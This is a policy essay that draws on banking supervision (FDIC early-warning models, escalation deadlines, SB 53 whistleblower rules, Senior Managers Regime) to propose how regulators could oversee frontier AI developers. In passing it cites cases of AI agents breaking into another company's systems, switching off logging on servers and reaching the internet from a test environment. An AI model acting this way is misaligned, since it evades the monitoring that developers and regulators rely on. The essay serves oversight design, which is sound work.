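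The growth system gives an early but weak warning. The FDIC ranked banks by their growth scores in December 1984 and followed them. The top tenth contained about a fifth of the banks that failed in each of the third, fourth and fifth years, twice what chance would give. But only 198 of its 1,467 banks, about 13 per cent, failed in the following decade or so. The top tenth also contained only 9 of the 108 banks that failed in the first year, while the bottom tenth contained 42, presumably because a bank close to failure has usually stopped growing. A supervisor who relaxes when a firm's growth slows may therefore do so when the firm is close to failure.

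FDIC researchers also measured how many false alarms would come with catching most failures. They flagged the fifth of banks with the most loans relative to assets in 1988, plus any remaining banks in the most profitable fifth. The flagged banks included 107 of the 133 banks in the study that failed in 1992 or 1993, or 80 per cent, but also 3,686 banks that survived, so 97 per cent of the alarms were false. Even this result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the two measures after they knew which banks had failed.

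On-site examiners predict bank failure better than screening does, at least shortly before it happens. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential data on US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that examiners' ratings strongly predicted failure within a year. Screening is therefore most useful for deciding where to send examiners.

### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

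Of 1,665 reviews that the FDIC's models prompted in those three years, only 47 changed how the agency supervised the bank. Staff did 1,204 of the reviews on the same 128 banks, each of which was on the list for at least seven of the 13 quarters, and only seven of those reviews led to a recommendation to visit the bank.

Most of the staff the inspector general interviewed wanted to drop repeat cases that raised no new concern. Senior managers replied that a bank that is an outlier every quarter should be reviewed every quarter, and the inspector general agreed. But some staff spent no more than an hour on a repeat review while others spent more than four, which suggests that some doubted the reviews were worthwhile. An AI supervisor could avoid this problem by recording, after each review, how much worse the figure must get to trigger another.

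Follow-up was useful when it happened. The inspector general traced 21 early visits or examinations, and all led to recommendations that the banks acted on.

### Choosing what to measure and where to set the alarm

There should be a plausible reason why an indicator would move before the harm. Collier and colleagues joke that with enough data one could find that banks with many left-handed tellers get poor ratings. The FDIC has dropped indicators whose flaws were less obvious. It removed dividends from SCOR because supervisors restrict dividends at troubled banks, so a low figure might only show that a supervisor had already acted. Its researchers discarded large deposits because the measure mostly identified banks in Texas. An AI supervisor would repeat the mistake of using dividends if it ordered a struggling developer to hire reviewers and then treated the number of reviewers as a sign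 of health.

The threshold for an alarm depends partly on how many alarms the staff can handle. The FDIC originally flagged banks with a 30 per cent chance of a downgrade, then raised the threshold to 35 per cent when a weakening economy produced too many reviews. By the time of the inspector general's evaluation, it was 50 per cent. Raising the threshold this way is realistic, but it makes the system less sensitive when more banks are in trouble. Borrowing examiners from elsewhere would be better if the budget allows it.

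The supervisor should compare each AI developer with a fixed level and with its own past record. The growth system relies on rankings, but these do not suit a handful of developers, because the order would stay the same if all of them let their monitoring weaken together.

Take the developer whose reviewers checked 40 per cent of its agents' actions at the start of a year and 7.5 per cent at the end. An alarm set at 30 per cent would have gone off after about two months, when the firm could still have slowed the agents or found more reviewers fairly easily.

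*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. A "key risk indicator" tracks a source of risk, usually what a model can do, and a "key control indicator" tracks whether the safeguards are strong enough. Each has a threshold. For instance, a developer might decide that once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks, the developer's monitoring must catch 95 per cent of planted attacks. The paper also recommends external indicators, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models for cybercrime.

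Developers' own documents often don't set a measurable standard for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues criticise one framework for promising "rigorous security protocols" at a certain point without defining "rigorous". The framework also scores each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards, but sets no level that the remaining risk must stay below. Without these details, a supervisor could not tell when the developer had broken its own rules.

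Research offers little help with the choice of levels. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and it omits monitoring and review to keep the survey manageable. A supervisor will have to start with rough levels and correct them.

### Seven indicators for AI developers

None of the indicators below has a published record of predicting failures at AI developers. The last column shows how far anyone has tried each one.

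| Indicator | Source | What it would warn of | How a firm could game it | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of agent use against review capacity | System logs and staffing records | Controls falling behind activity | Count a quick automated scan as a review | Growth tried at banks; proposed for AI |
| Age of open supervisory findings | The supervisor's own files | Managers who do not fix known faults | Close a finding on paper and let the fault return under another name | Bank supervisors keep the records; proposed for AI |
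| Days between final model and release | Timestamps on model files and tests | Testing cut short by a launch date | Call a model "final" early and keep changing it | Only proposed |
| Near misses, and the share that outsiders found first | Incident logs and reports from third parties | Weak containment or weak monitoring | Narrow the definition, or look less hard | Some developers have counted them; proposed as a supervisory alarm |
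| Departures of safety staff | Payroll, and exit interviews by the supervisor | Lost expertise, or lost trust in managers | Move other staff into jobs with "safety" in the title | Only proposed |
| Relaxed thresholds | Dated copies of frameworks and test procedures | Rules that bend to fit results | Reinterpret a rule without changing its text | Outside groups track published policies; proposed for supervisors |
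| Test results close to a limit | Complete test records, including discarded runs | Capabilities about to outgrow safeguards | Test less thoroughly, or report the most favourable run | Developers set such limits themselves; proposed as a supervisory alarm |

Firms will dispute what these figures mean. A bank appealing its rating to the FDIC (2025) argued that its staff had not grown in line with its loans because it had become more efficient. A developer that uses AI systems to review its agents will make the same argument, and the developer may be right. The supervisor should therefore consider review capacity alongside a measure of results, such as how many planted incidents the reviewers catch.

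The age of an unresolved finding can also mislead, because it depends partly on how the supervisor follows up. A finding may be two years old because the firm ignored it or because the supervisor didn't pursue it. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve and the FDIC escalate their concerns about banks.

Staff departures are a particularly noisy indicator. If three people leave a safety team of twelve, a quarter of the team has gone, but a rival may have offered them more money, or a share listing may have made them rich. Exit interviews would help to distinguish these departures from those caused by a loss of confidence in managers. The share of near misses that outsiders noticed before the developer did is more informative than the total number, and a developer can't improve that share by looking less hard for problems.

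An early-warning model can fail when banks report false data. BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone received extremely good SCOR ratings before they failed, because both had substantially misstated their accounts. Examiners uncovered the fraud. More ordinary optimism in accounts also matters. Correia and colleagues found that corrections to accounts after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's recorded capital over its last five years.

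A regulator should base its indicators, where it can, on records that an AI developer needs for its own business, such as bills for computing power. A record that engineers and accountants use every day is harder to falsify than a figure that exists only for the regulator. The indicators' definitions should stay fixed for at least a year. If a developer's test results repeatedly fall just under a limit, the regulator should rerun some of the tests.

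### How much one alarm is worth

Suppose a supervisor watches five developers for a year, which gives it 20 developer-quarters. In two of these, a developer has a serious control failure. The supervisor has an indicator that catches 80 per cent of failures and falsely flags 20 per cent of the quarters in which nothing is wrong. On average:

- true alarms: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- false alarms: 18 × 0.2 = 3.6
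- share of alarms that are right: 1.6 ÷ 5.2 = 31 per cent

This invented indicator is better than the banking ones, but about two in three of its alarms would still be false, because sound quarters are much more common than bad ones. It is still useful, since an alarm raises the chance of a failure from 10 per cent to about one in three, and if there is no alarm the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

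The supervisor could act only when two indicators go off together. Suppose each catches 80 per cent of failures and falsely flags 20 per cent of sound quarters. If their errors are independent, together they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of failures and falsely flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of sound quarters. With 2 failures and 18 sound quarters, that gives an average of 1.28 true alarms and 0.72 false ones, so 64 per cent of alarms are right. But the supervisor misses 36 per cent of failures, compared with 20 per cent using one indicator.

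Real indicators are rarely independent. A big launch may set off several at once, because the developer uses more agents, tests for fewer days and loses tired staff, even if no serious failure follows. If the second indicator half the time merely repeats the first and is otherwise independent, only 40 per cent of double alarms are right. If it always repeats the first, the figure is 31 per cent, the same as for one indicator alone.

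With two failures a year, a supervisor will also wait a long time to learn how good its indicators are, because the measured catch rate in the first year can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Near misses and planted incidents can provide more cases, though an indicator that predicts small failures may not predict large ones.

### Fixing the response in advance

In March 2005, FDIC staff warned the agency's risk committee that American housing was starting to look like a credit-fed boom that could end in a "systemic bust". *Bank Supervision*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the crisis that followed, reports that the staff recommended more research, guidance for banks and public communication. Regulators issued guidance on unconventional mortgages in September 2006, after house prices had peaked that summer, and on commercial property lending in December. The FDIC observes that identifying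 a risk is very different from getting agencies to agree to act on it, particularly while the risky business is profitable.

A supervisor can have much of the argument about how to respond to a warning before one comes. For each indicator, it should write down the level that triggers a response, the response itself, the deadline and the official responsible, and tell the developers. An official who decides not to respond should have to sign a short explanation. This would help even where no law requires a response.

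The FDIC's review deadlines are too slow for AI supervision. Accounts for 31 March become available at the end of May, staff complete the review by 15 July, and any visit must begin by 15 September. That is 168 days after the accounts' date, and a developer may well have released its next major model by then. An AI supervisor would need figures weekly or monthly and a first answer within days.

Regulators should respond more strongly when an alarm is more likely to be right. The percentages here come from the invented example, and the deadlines are suggestions.

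| What the supervisor sees | Chance of a serious failure | Response it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm from the single indicator | 3% | Continue random checks |
| One alarm | 31% | Request raw records within five days, and visit if they do not explain it |
| Two alarms that share a source or a cause | Between 31% and 64% | Treat as one alarm, and check the source itself |
| Two independent alarms | 64% | Start an on-site examination within a week, and seek a short delay to any related expansion |
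| Direct evidence, such as an agent in another company's system | Close to certain | Require containment immediately |

After a single alarm, checking a developer's records for five days is generally better than imposing a delay, because the check is a small burden and usually makes the odds clearer. The case for a delay is that it might prevent a catastrophe. If a delay costs $50 million and always prevents the failure when there is one, then at a 31 per cent chance of failure it is worth imposing whenever the failure would cost more than about $163 million. On that basis, a supervisor worried about losses in the billions should delay every time. But this would stop sound developers between three and four times a year, and the policy would probably lose its political support before it caught much. A short delay on one alarm is reasonable when a developer is about to do something that nobody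 can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

The supervisor must also accurately record how it responded to alarms. FDIC staff entered the wrong code for 52 of 112 follow-ups, mostly through an innocent misunderstanding, and the agency's reports overstated how much extra on-site supervision the alarms led to.

### Warnings from outside the firm

The most useful second warning comes from someone who does not depend on the developer's data. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. If a supervisor had run a contact point for victims of such attacks, it could have asked every frontier developer which cybersecurity tests were running on those dates, and the developer responsible might have found the cause sooner.

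Customers see how a model behaves in ordinary use, which a test may not show. Most of their complaints will be about prices and wrong answers, so a supervisor should look for several unconnected customers reporting the same dangerous behaviour. Cloud companies and banks are also well placed to notice strange activity by AI agents.

The gap between government testers' result and the developer's on the same test can serve as an early-warning indicator. A large gap might mean that the developer tested carelessly, or only that the government testers used better tools, so the two should rerun the test together. Outside testers are independent of the developer's management, but they are unlikely to discover that the developer has stopped reading its logs.

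### Who SB 53 protects

Employees can discover that, and they may raise the alarm years before a failure, as Dr Smith did at HBOS. But employees who speak up may lose very well-paid jobs, so the number of warnings depends on what the law does for them.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the California act protects all employees who report a violation of it, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

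| Person | Reports a violation of SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic risk without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Employee whose contract is not under California law | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

A software engineer might notice that her company's agents have learned to switch off logging on some servers. The company has broken no promise and nobody has been hurt, so there may be no violation to report. If her job is to keep the servers running, she is probably not a covered employee. A security engineer on another team might be, but the Institute for Law & AI considers the scope of the term ambiguous, and few people will risk their careers to find out how a court would interpret it.

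Even a covered employee's concern must be about a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. That definition is demanding and excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong, because the law protects the people who run safety tests and anyone who reports a violation. It is less useful as a source of early warnings, though. The earliest signs of trouble often involve conduct that no rule forbids yet, and the engineers who see them may not work in safety, which would leave them unprotected.

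It would be reasonable to extend the second tier to every employee, and to contractors, who often do the testing. The best argument for keeping the tier narrow is that specialists can judge a catastrophic risk, while other staff might raise false alarms or reveal trade secrets. But a regulator can cope with some mistaken reports. The protection also covers reports to regulators or within the company, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, which weakens the concern about secrets.

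SB 53 also requires large developers to run anonymous reporting channels. These are useful for problems that managers want to know about, but less so when the managers are the problem or when only a few people could have written the report. A supervisor should have its own channel and take care not to expose the source when it follows up. If the engineer tells the supervisor about the missing logs, for example, it could ask all the developers for server records from the same week, so that her employer has no reason to suspect a tip.

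## Turning a finding into action in time

Suppose the server records confirm the engineer's tip that agents at her company have switched off logging on some machines. The supervisor still has to get the company to fix the fault before it does harm, and bank supervisors have often failed at this step. According to the GAO, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had identified many concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018. Neither agency took enforcement action that would have required the banks to address them, and both banks failed in March 2023.

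### Why supervisors wait

After the 2008 financial crisis, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, including José Viñals and Jonathan Fiechter, asked why countries with broadly the same banking rules had fared so differently. *The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, 2010) concluded that supervisors need both the ability and the will to act. Ability comes from legal powers, enough staff, sound internal organisation and good relations with other agencies. The will to act is harder to create and depends on a clear mandate, independence, accountability, skilled staff and some distance from the industry.

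When a regulator fails to act, outsiders can't easily tell whether it lacked the power or the will. The Federal Reserve had ample power. Jeremy Newell, a bank lawyer who once worked there, told Congress that regulators' powers over an unsafe bank were "more akin to an armory than a toolkit" (Newell (2023), in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*). An official who oversees AI developers in California could want to act but have few powers to use.

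Supervisors wait partly to gather more evidence. *Good Supervision*, a later IMF paper (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023), points out that the burden of proof usually falls on the supervisor, and that a bank may deteriorate faster than the supervisor can prepare a case. More evidence strengthens the case, but the fault can become more expensive to correct in the meantime.

Seeking consensus slows decisions further, since one doubtful colleague can hold up a decision and no one person is to blame for the delay. Fullenkamp (2023), in *Silicon Valley Bank Inter Alia*, would let individual supervisors and regional offices take stronger action first and have others review it afterwards. He accepts that this requires well-trained people who stay in the job. But supervisors can also consult too little. The GAO found that the FDIC had no formal process to ensure that decision-makers consulted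 the examination team and other relevant staff before deciding on escalation. A sensible compromise is for one official to hear everybody and then decide by a fixed date.

An earlier rating can also make supervisors slower to act. The Federal Reserve typically takes enforcement action against banks with an overall rating of 3 or worse, according to the GAO, so an outdated satisfactory rating can delay enforcement as well as the downgrade. *Act early or pay later* (Balan, Restoy and Zamil, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), suggests training supervisors to notice "anchoring", the habit of staying too close to a first estimate. It might work better to ask someone who hasn't seen the old rating to judge the evidence.

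Supervisors also fear being wrong in public. If they restrict a healthy firm, the harm is visible immediately and the firm will complain to politicians. They also can't prove they were right to restrict a firm that would otherwise have failed, because the failure never happens. Adrian and colleagues add that supervisors worry about lawsuits and about setting off a panic. Panic is less of a worry with AI developers, because their customers can't cause a collapse by leaving overnight, although a listed developer's shares might fall.

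Finally, the industry can capture its regulator, and this is hard to tell apart from ordinary tact. All the authorities that Balan and colleagues studied regarded friendly persuasion as an effective first step, and it often is. But a regulator that sends a third friendly letter about the same fault is more likely to be captured than one that has sent only its first.

### What seven months of delay would mean for AI

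Federal Reserve staff spent more than seven months preparing the memorandum they never delivered to Silicon Valley Bank. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the same delay would multiply it by

2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

If a model could finish ten-hour tasks when the supervisor wrote the finding, its successors could finish 34-hour tasks by the time the supervisor acted.

| Delay | Length of task multiplied by |
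|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 8 |
| 18 months | 23 |

The last two rows cover the usual interval between bank examinations. If an AI supervisor waited that long to check whether a firm had fixed a fault, the technology would have changed greatly.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, task length would only double during the delay. Longer tasks also don't translate directly into more danger. A missing background check is about as serious in October as it was in March, but missing logs become more dangerous as agents do more work without supervision.

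### Giving each finding a deadline and a default

With most of these causes of delay, waiting requires no decision. A supervisor can change this by making the next step happen automatically unless an official stops it. Balan and colleagues call this "escalate or explain". Adrian and colleagues similarly suggest that stronger measures could become mandatory after a set period.

The developer whose 400 employees could copy its model weights shows how such a procedure might work. The numbers and deadlines are illustrative.

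| What the supervisor writes down | Example |
|---|---|
| The fault, and the test for closing the finding | 400 people can copy the weights; the finding closes when the supervisor's own check finds no more than 40 |
| The person responsible at the firm | The head of security |
| The person responsible at the supervisor | One named examiner |
| The deadline | 60 days, with evidence of progress after 30 |
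| The default next step | On day 61, an order to cut access to 40 people |
| The terms of any extension | One only, with a written reason signed by a senior official and temporary protection in the meantime |

If the supervisor issues the finding on 1 March, the deadline is 30 April. Suppose the company asks for three more months because of a launch. The senior official would have to sign a statement that 400 people may go on copying the weights until the end of July, and give a reason. The launch would be a poor reason, because it makes the weights more attractive to thieves. The official might allow two more weeks if the company immediately limited access to 100 people. By mid-May the company would have fixed the fault or be under an order to do so, well before the theft in August.

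In August 2023, the FDIC told examiners to consider enforcement action when a bank had not corrected a serious matter by the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. The GAO noted that the guidance set no deadline for the written justification. If the guidance had been in force earlier, staff would have had to consider escalating their concerns about Signature Bank as early as 2019, but they could still have decided against it. The FDIC said it planned to require escalation in such cases.

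Someone also has to notice when a deadline passes. In a later review, the GAO found that the FDIC had no central system for tracking its recommendations to banks. An agency that supervises five AI developers could manage with a single list of overdue findings, sent to its head every week.

Some repairs take a long time. Adrian and colleagues would consider exceptions for large computing projects, and a developer may need a year to rebuild its access system. In such cases, the supervisor could set a deadline for each stage and require temporary protection from the start. Balan and colleagues would save staff time by letting a firm's internal auditors close less serious findings, while the supervisor verifies the most serious ones itself.

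A strict procedure could make examiners reluctant to start it. An examiner who knows that a finding will lead to a dispute in 60 days may offer informal advice instead, as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did about interest-rate risk. The supervisor should record informal advice too, and turn it into a finding if the problem recurs.

### Fixed triggers and discretion

American bank law already has a set of automatic steps called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by capital, and regulators must take increasingly severe measures as a bank falls through the bottom three. They can restrict a bank's activities or make it replace directors, and in the lowest category the authority that chartered the bank can close it.

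This system is weak because capital often falls late. Tarullo (2026) explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that Silicon Valley Bank reported capital well above the minimum because, under the rules for a bank of its size, most losses on its bonds did not count until it sold them. The trigger therefore gave no warning as the bank grew steadily more fragile. The GAO and others have criticised the reliance on capital since the 1990s, and the GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk, concentration and poor management.

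Congress asked for something similar in a 2010 law, which told the Federal Reserve to create early triggers, based on more than capital, for large bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it. Congress had not acted on the GAO's newer recommendation by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its escalation procedures.

Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion to the GAO, arguing that specific criteria would leave examiners little room to deal with a new kind of risk or a particular bank's circumstances. This argument is fair, and it is stronger for AI, where nobody has agreed on a measure as good as capital. Tarullo also worries that trying to systematise supervisors' work may discourage them from using the judgement that makes them useful.

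But discretion did not help much at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve gave its examiners ten factors to consider before escalating, including the number of open findings, but did not say how many were too many. According to a BIS report cited by the GAO, rules can overlook risks in unusual firms, but they secure a basic level of compliance and make the consequences predictable.

Another part of the same banking law combines the two approaches well, leaving the first step to the regulator's judgement and making the second compulsory. If a bank falls short of certain standards for management, pay or the quality of its assets, the regulator may ask for a plan to correct the fault. If the bank then fails to produce an acceptable plan or to carry it out, the regulator must order it to correct the fault.

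This would suit AI supervision. Officials could use their judgement to decide whether a developer's monitoring is inadequate, which is a difficult technical question. It is much easier to establish whether the developer met the deadline for improving it. A law that required action only after a missed deadline would let officials use their expertise and still limit how long they could wait.

### Grace periods for firms that grow quickly

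Laws often, and reasonably, apply stricter duties to larger firms, but moving a firm from one set of duties to the next takes time. In *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pedro Batista, who teaches banking law at the University of Leeds, argues that this creates a hidden grace period. A firm that has just crossed a threshold still receives much of the leniency it had before, just when fast growth may be making it riskier.

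Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021. It did not have to hold enough liquid assets to survive its own stress test until July 2022. A stricter standard liquidity ratio, which had a different threshold, applied only from that December, three months before the bank failed. The bank's first ratings as a large bank also came late.

The AI laws in California and New York have a similar gap. Both impose some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose a start-up has trained a model above the computing threshold and earned $200 million in 2026. Its 2027 revenue passes $500 million at the end of May, but the duties for large developers don't apply until January 2028, seven months later. If the trend holds, the length of task its models can complete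 will grow by a factor of 3.4 in that time.

A computing threshold can also miss a capable model, as SB 1047 would probably have done with o1-mini, and then it never triggers stricter duties for that model. Adrian and colleagues warn that size alone is a poor guide to which banks need attention, and the same seems true of AI developers.

A newly large company may reasonably need time to hire security staff and write documents it has never had to write before. But a supervisor could give it a year to complete the paperwork while insisting that it fix known faults immediately. Batista does not propose detailed reforms, though he suggests linking supervisory action more directly to growth and asking officials to justify any decision that prolongs the transition.

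For AI, the legislature could base the test on revenue from the last three months, multiplied by four, instead of revenue from the previous calendar year. The start-up would then have come under the stricter duties in 2027. A supervisor could also use developers' growth plans to see which ones expect to cross a threshold within a year, and examine them before they do. Open findings should keep their original deadlines when a firm moves into a higher tier.

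### What authorities can do to an AI developer in December 2026

An escalation procedure needs remedies that regulators are willing to use. Tarullo describes how the first federal bank supervisors, in the 1860s, could close a bank that broke the law but had few milder remedies. They often let modest breaches pass because closing the bank was so drastic. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966, which let supervisors stop an unsafe practice without closing the bank, and civil fines in 1978.

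American states can impose modest fines on AI developers but have few ways to escalate after that. The European Union has a fuller set of powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of its AI Act.

| Authority | What it can require | Maximum fine | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information, access to test a model, compliance and risk reduction; it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict a model on the EU market; less clear before the first release |
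| California | The documents and incident reports listed in SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None in SB 53 |
| New York, from January 2027 | The documents and incident reports listed in the RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the RAISE Act |
| US federal government; United Kingdom | Nothing under a frontier AI statute, since neither has one | None specific to frontier AI | None specific to frontier AI |

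Illinois will also be able to seek civil penalties when SB 315 takes effect in January.

The difference in fines is large. At its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. California's fine can still matter if a developer commits many violations or cares about the publicity, but it is unlikely to outweigh the value of a major launch.

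The EU's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the first binding requests to developers date from that month. No fine or order restricting a frontier model had turned up by early December. The Commission may first ask for information, then evaluate the model, then discuss the results with the developer before it demands any measures. If each stage took ten weeks, the process would last about seven months. The Commission could avoid some of this delay by setting the deadline for each stage at the start.

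The EU's powers inside a company are also uncertain. The Act mainly regulates models that a developer places on the European market, so a developer might argue that the Commission can't restrict one that only its own staff use. This is a serious gap because heavy internal use of agents is one of the clearest ways growth can raise risk.

A state that can't delay a release itself could ask a court to do so. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful practice. But a court needs evidence and time, and a supervisor who first contacts the state's lawyers a week before a launch will probably be too late. In New York, the supervisor could by default send the attorney general a complete file after a missed deadline, provided the fault also breaks the law.

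If a regulator cannot order changes, the rest of its escalation procedure only lets it request them more firmly. State legislatures could give their AI offices an intermediate power, such as a 30-day order to stop a specified activity while the developer fixes a specified fault. Such an order would be easier to use than a ban, and developers would find it harder to ignore than a fine.

### The danger of arbitrary orders

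Newell criticized bank supervision for coming to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". In his account, the Federal Reserve's examiners were assertive enough with Silicon Valley Bank, but mostly about governance and compliance procedures, and they let its liquidity shortfall pass. Newell is a fellow of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, although he testified in a personal capacity. His example is still a good one, and it supports focusing supervision on the gravest risks more than weakening it.

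American bank regulators have recently moved closer to this view. A presentation from Columbia SIPA (2026), Columbia University's school of public affairs, describes how they have raised the threshold for formal findings and come to rely more on informal solutions. Supporters expect these changes to focus supervisors on material financial risks and reduce the burden on banks. The presentation also summarises research which found that supervision works best when supervisors act early.

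Strict supervision also has drawbacks. In their work on failing banks, Luck and Correia estimated the effect of strictness by comparing supervisors who differed in how strict they were during the financial crisis. Stricter supervisors made troubled banks recognise more losses and closed them sooner, which reduced the cost to the deposit insurer but also reduced lending. A strict AI supervisor would similarly delay some useful products, and nobody has measured how many.

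Tarullo thinks the underlying difficulty is that Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Without that standard, almost any bank failure can look like a supervisory failure, and supervisors' demands can nearly always seem justified on safety grounds. He thinks supervisors should keep firms from undermining the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve, but should not quietly raise that level or tell firms how to design their governance.

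This is harder to apply to AI developers, because hardly any rules set a level of safety for them. Where banking rules don't cover an issue, Tarullo accepts that supervisors must make the basic trade-off themselves, preferably with guidance from senior officials. An AI supervisor would have to do this most of the time, so the risk of arbitrary orders is greater than in banking. The agency could reduce that risk by publishing a short list of harms that justify an order, such as theft of model weights or agents escaping monitoring, and leaving everything else to the firm.

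The supervisor should also require a specific result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, it can reasonably order that no more than 40 people be able to copy the model's weights. If it also picks the security software and redraws the organisation chart, it is making management's decisions, and it will share the blame if its design fails.

Written reasons would show a developer which harm an order is meant to prevent and what evidence the supervisor relied on. They would also let the agency check whether it treats similar firms alike. Adrian and colleagues recommend making such comparisons regularly, partly because firms are then less likely to challenge decisions as unfair.

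A developer should be able to appeal an order to a panel whose members took no part in issuing it. But if every appeal suspended the order, a developer could gain months just by filing one. Orders to contain an immediate danger should therefore stay in force during the appeal, and the panel should rule on them within about two weeks. Less urgent orders could wait for the outcome. If the panel overturns an order, the supervisor should publish the reasons as far as confidentiality allows, so that other developers know what the supervisor may not demand.

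## Holding directors and executives to account

Orders and fines apply to the company, and by the time one is imposed, the executive who overrode a safety warning may have left with several years of bonuses. Lawmakers have tried to give directors and executives a personal reason to be careful by assigning them responsibilities in advance, making them sign statements, taking back their pay or letting others sue them. Nearly all the experience with these methods comes from outside AI.

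### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

The FSA punished only one HBOS executive after the bank failed. In 2012 it fined Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending, £500,000 and banned him from senior jobs in the industry. Many decisions at failed banks had passed through committees, so regulators struggled to show that any one person was to blame. To solve this problem, Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016.

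Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that the firm must assign to someone. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Parliament first passed a version that required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but replaced it before it took effect.

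In 2018 the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the bank's supplier was ready. An AI developer's head of security could likewise be asked whether they had done enough to check the outside organisations the developer relies on. *Who Can Say No?* notes that Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment that another organisation ran.

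Regulators have completed only a few such cases against senior managers at banks. In the main official evaluation, which the PRA published in 2020, about 95 per cent of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because supervised firms were telling their supervisor that its rules worked. Firms' preference for simplifying the regime over abolishing it is a little more persuasive. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* describes a widespread wish to streamline it without undermining its benefits.

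HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the government and regulators aim to halve the regime's burden. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). They cover matters such as criminal-record checks and the upkeep of responsibility statements. The larger changes need legislation. The duty to take reasonable steps is in statute, so the regulators could not have removed it themselves.

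### Signatures and pay

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, that they have evaluated the controls behind it, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in those controls. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful.

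Prosecutors have found this threat hard to carry out. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research. They could not tell how much of this shift the signatures caused, because the act also changed many other things.

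A certificate signed by an AI developer's chief executive would be most useful if it stated something specific, such as "every hacking test since 1 July ran with monitoring switched on, except the four listed here". A sensible chief executive would ask someone to check that statement before signing it, but could sign that the company "manages risk responsibly" without checking anything.

Clawback means taking back pay that an executive has already received. Since 2023, listed American companies have had to recover excess bonuses from executives when the company corrects its accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule now applies to Anthropic, but a safety failure would not trigger it unless the company also had to correct its accounts. Deferred pay fits AI better because, if harm appears later, the company can cancel a bonus it has not yet paid. Britain requires banks to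 defer part of senior managers' bonuses, though it cut the minimum period from eight years to four in 2025.

Chan and colleagues found that American firms that voluntarily adopted clawbacks later made fewer corrections to their accounts, but manipulated their earnings more through real business decisions. Managers seem to avoid whatever triggers the penalty. If a developer took back bonuses after every reported incident, it would probably get fewer reports. A better trigger would be ignoring or hiding a warning.

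### Suing directors

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf have to show that directors made no real attempt to set up such a system, or that they consciously ignored the problems it revealed. Showing that directors were careless is not enough, and most of these claims fail before trial.

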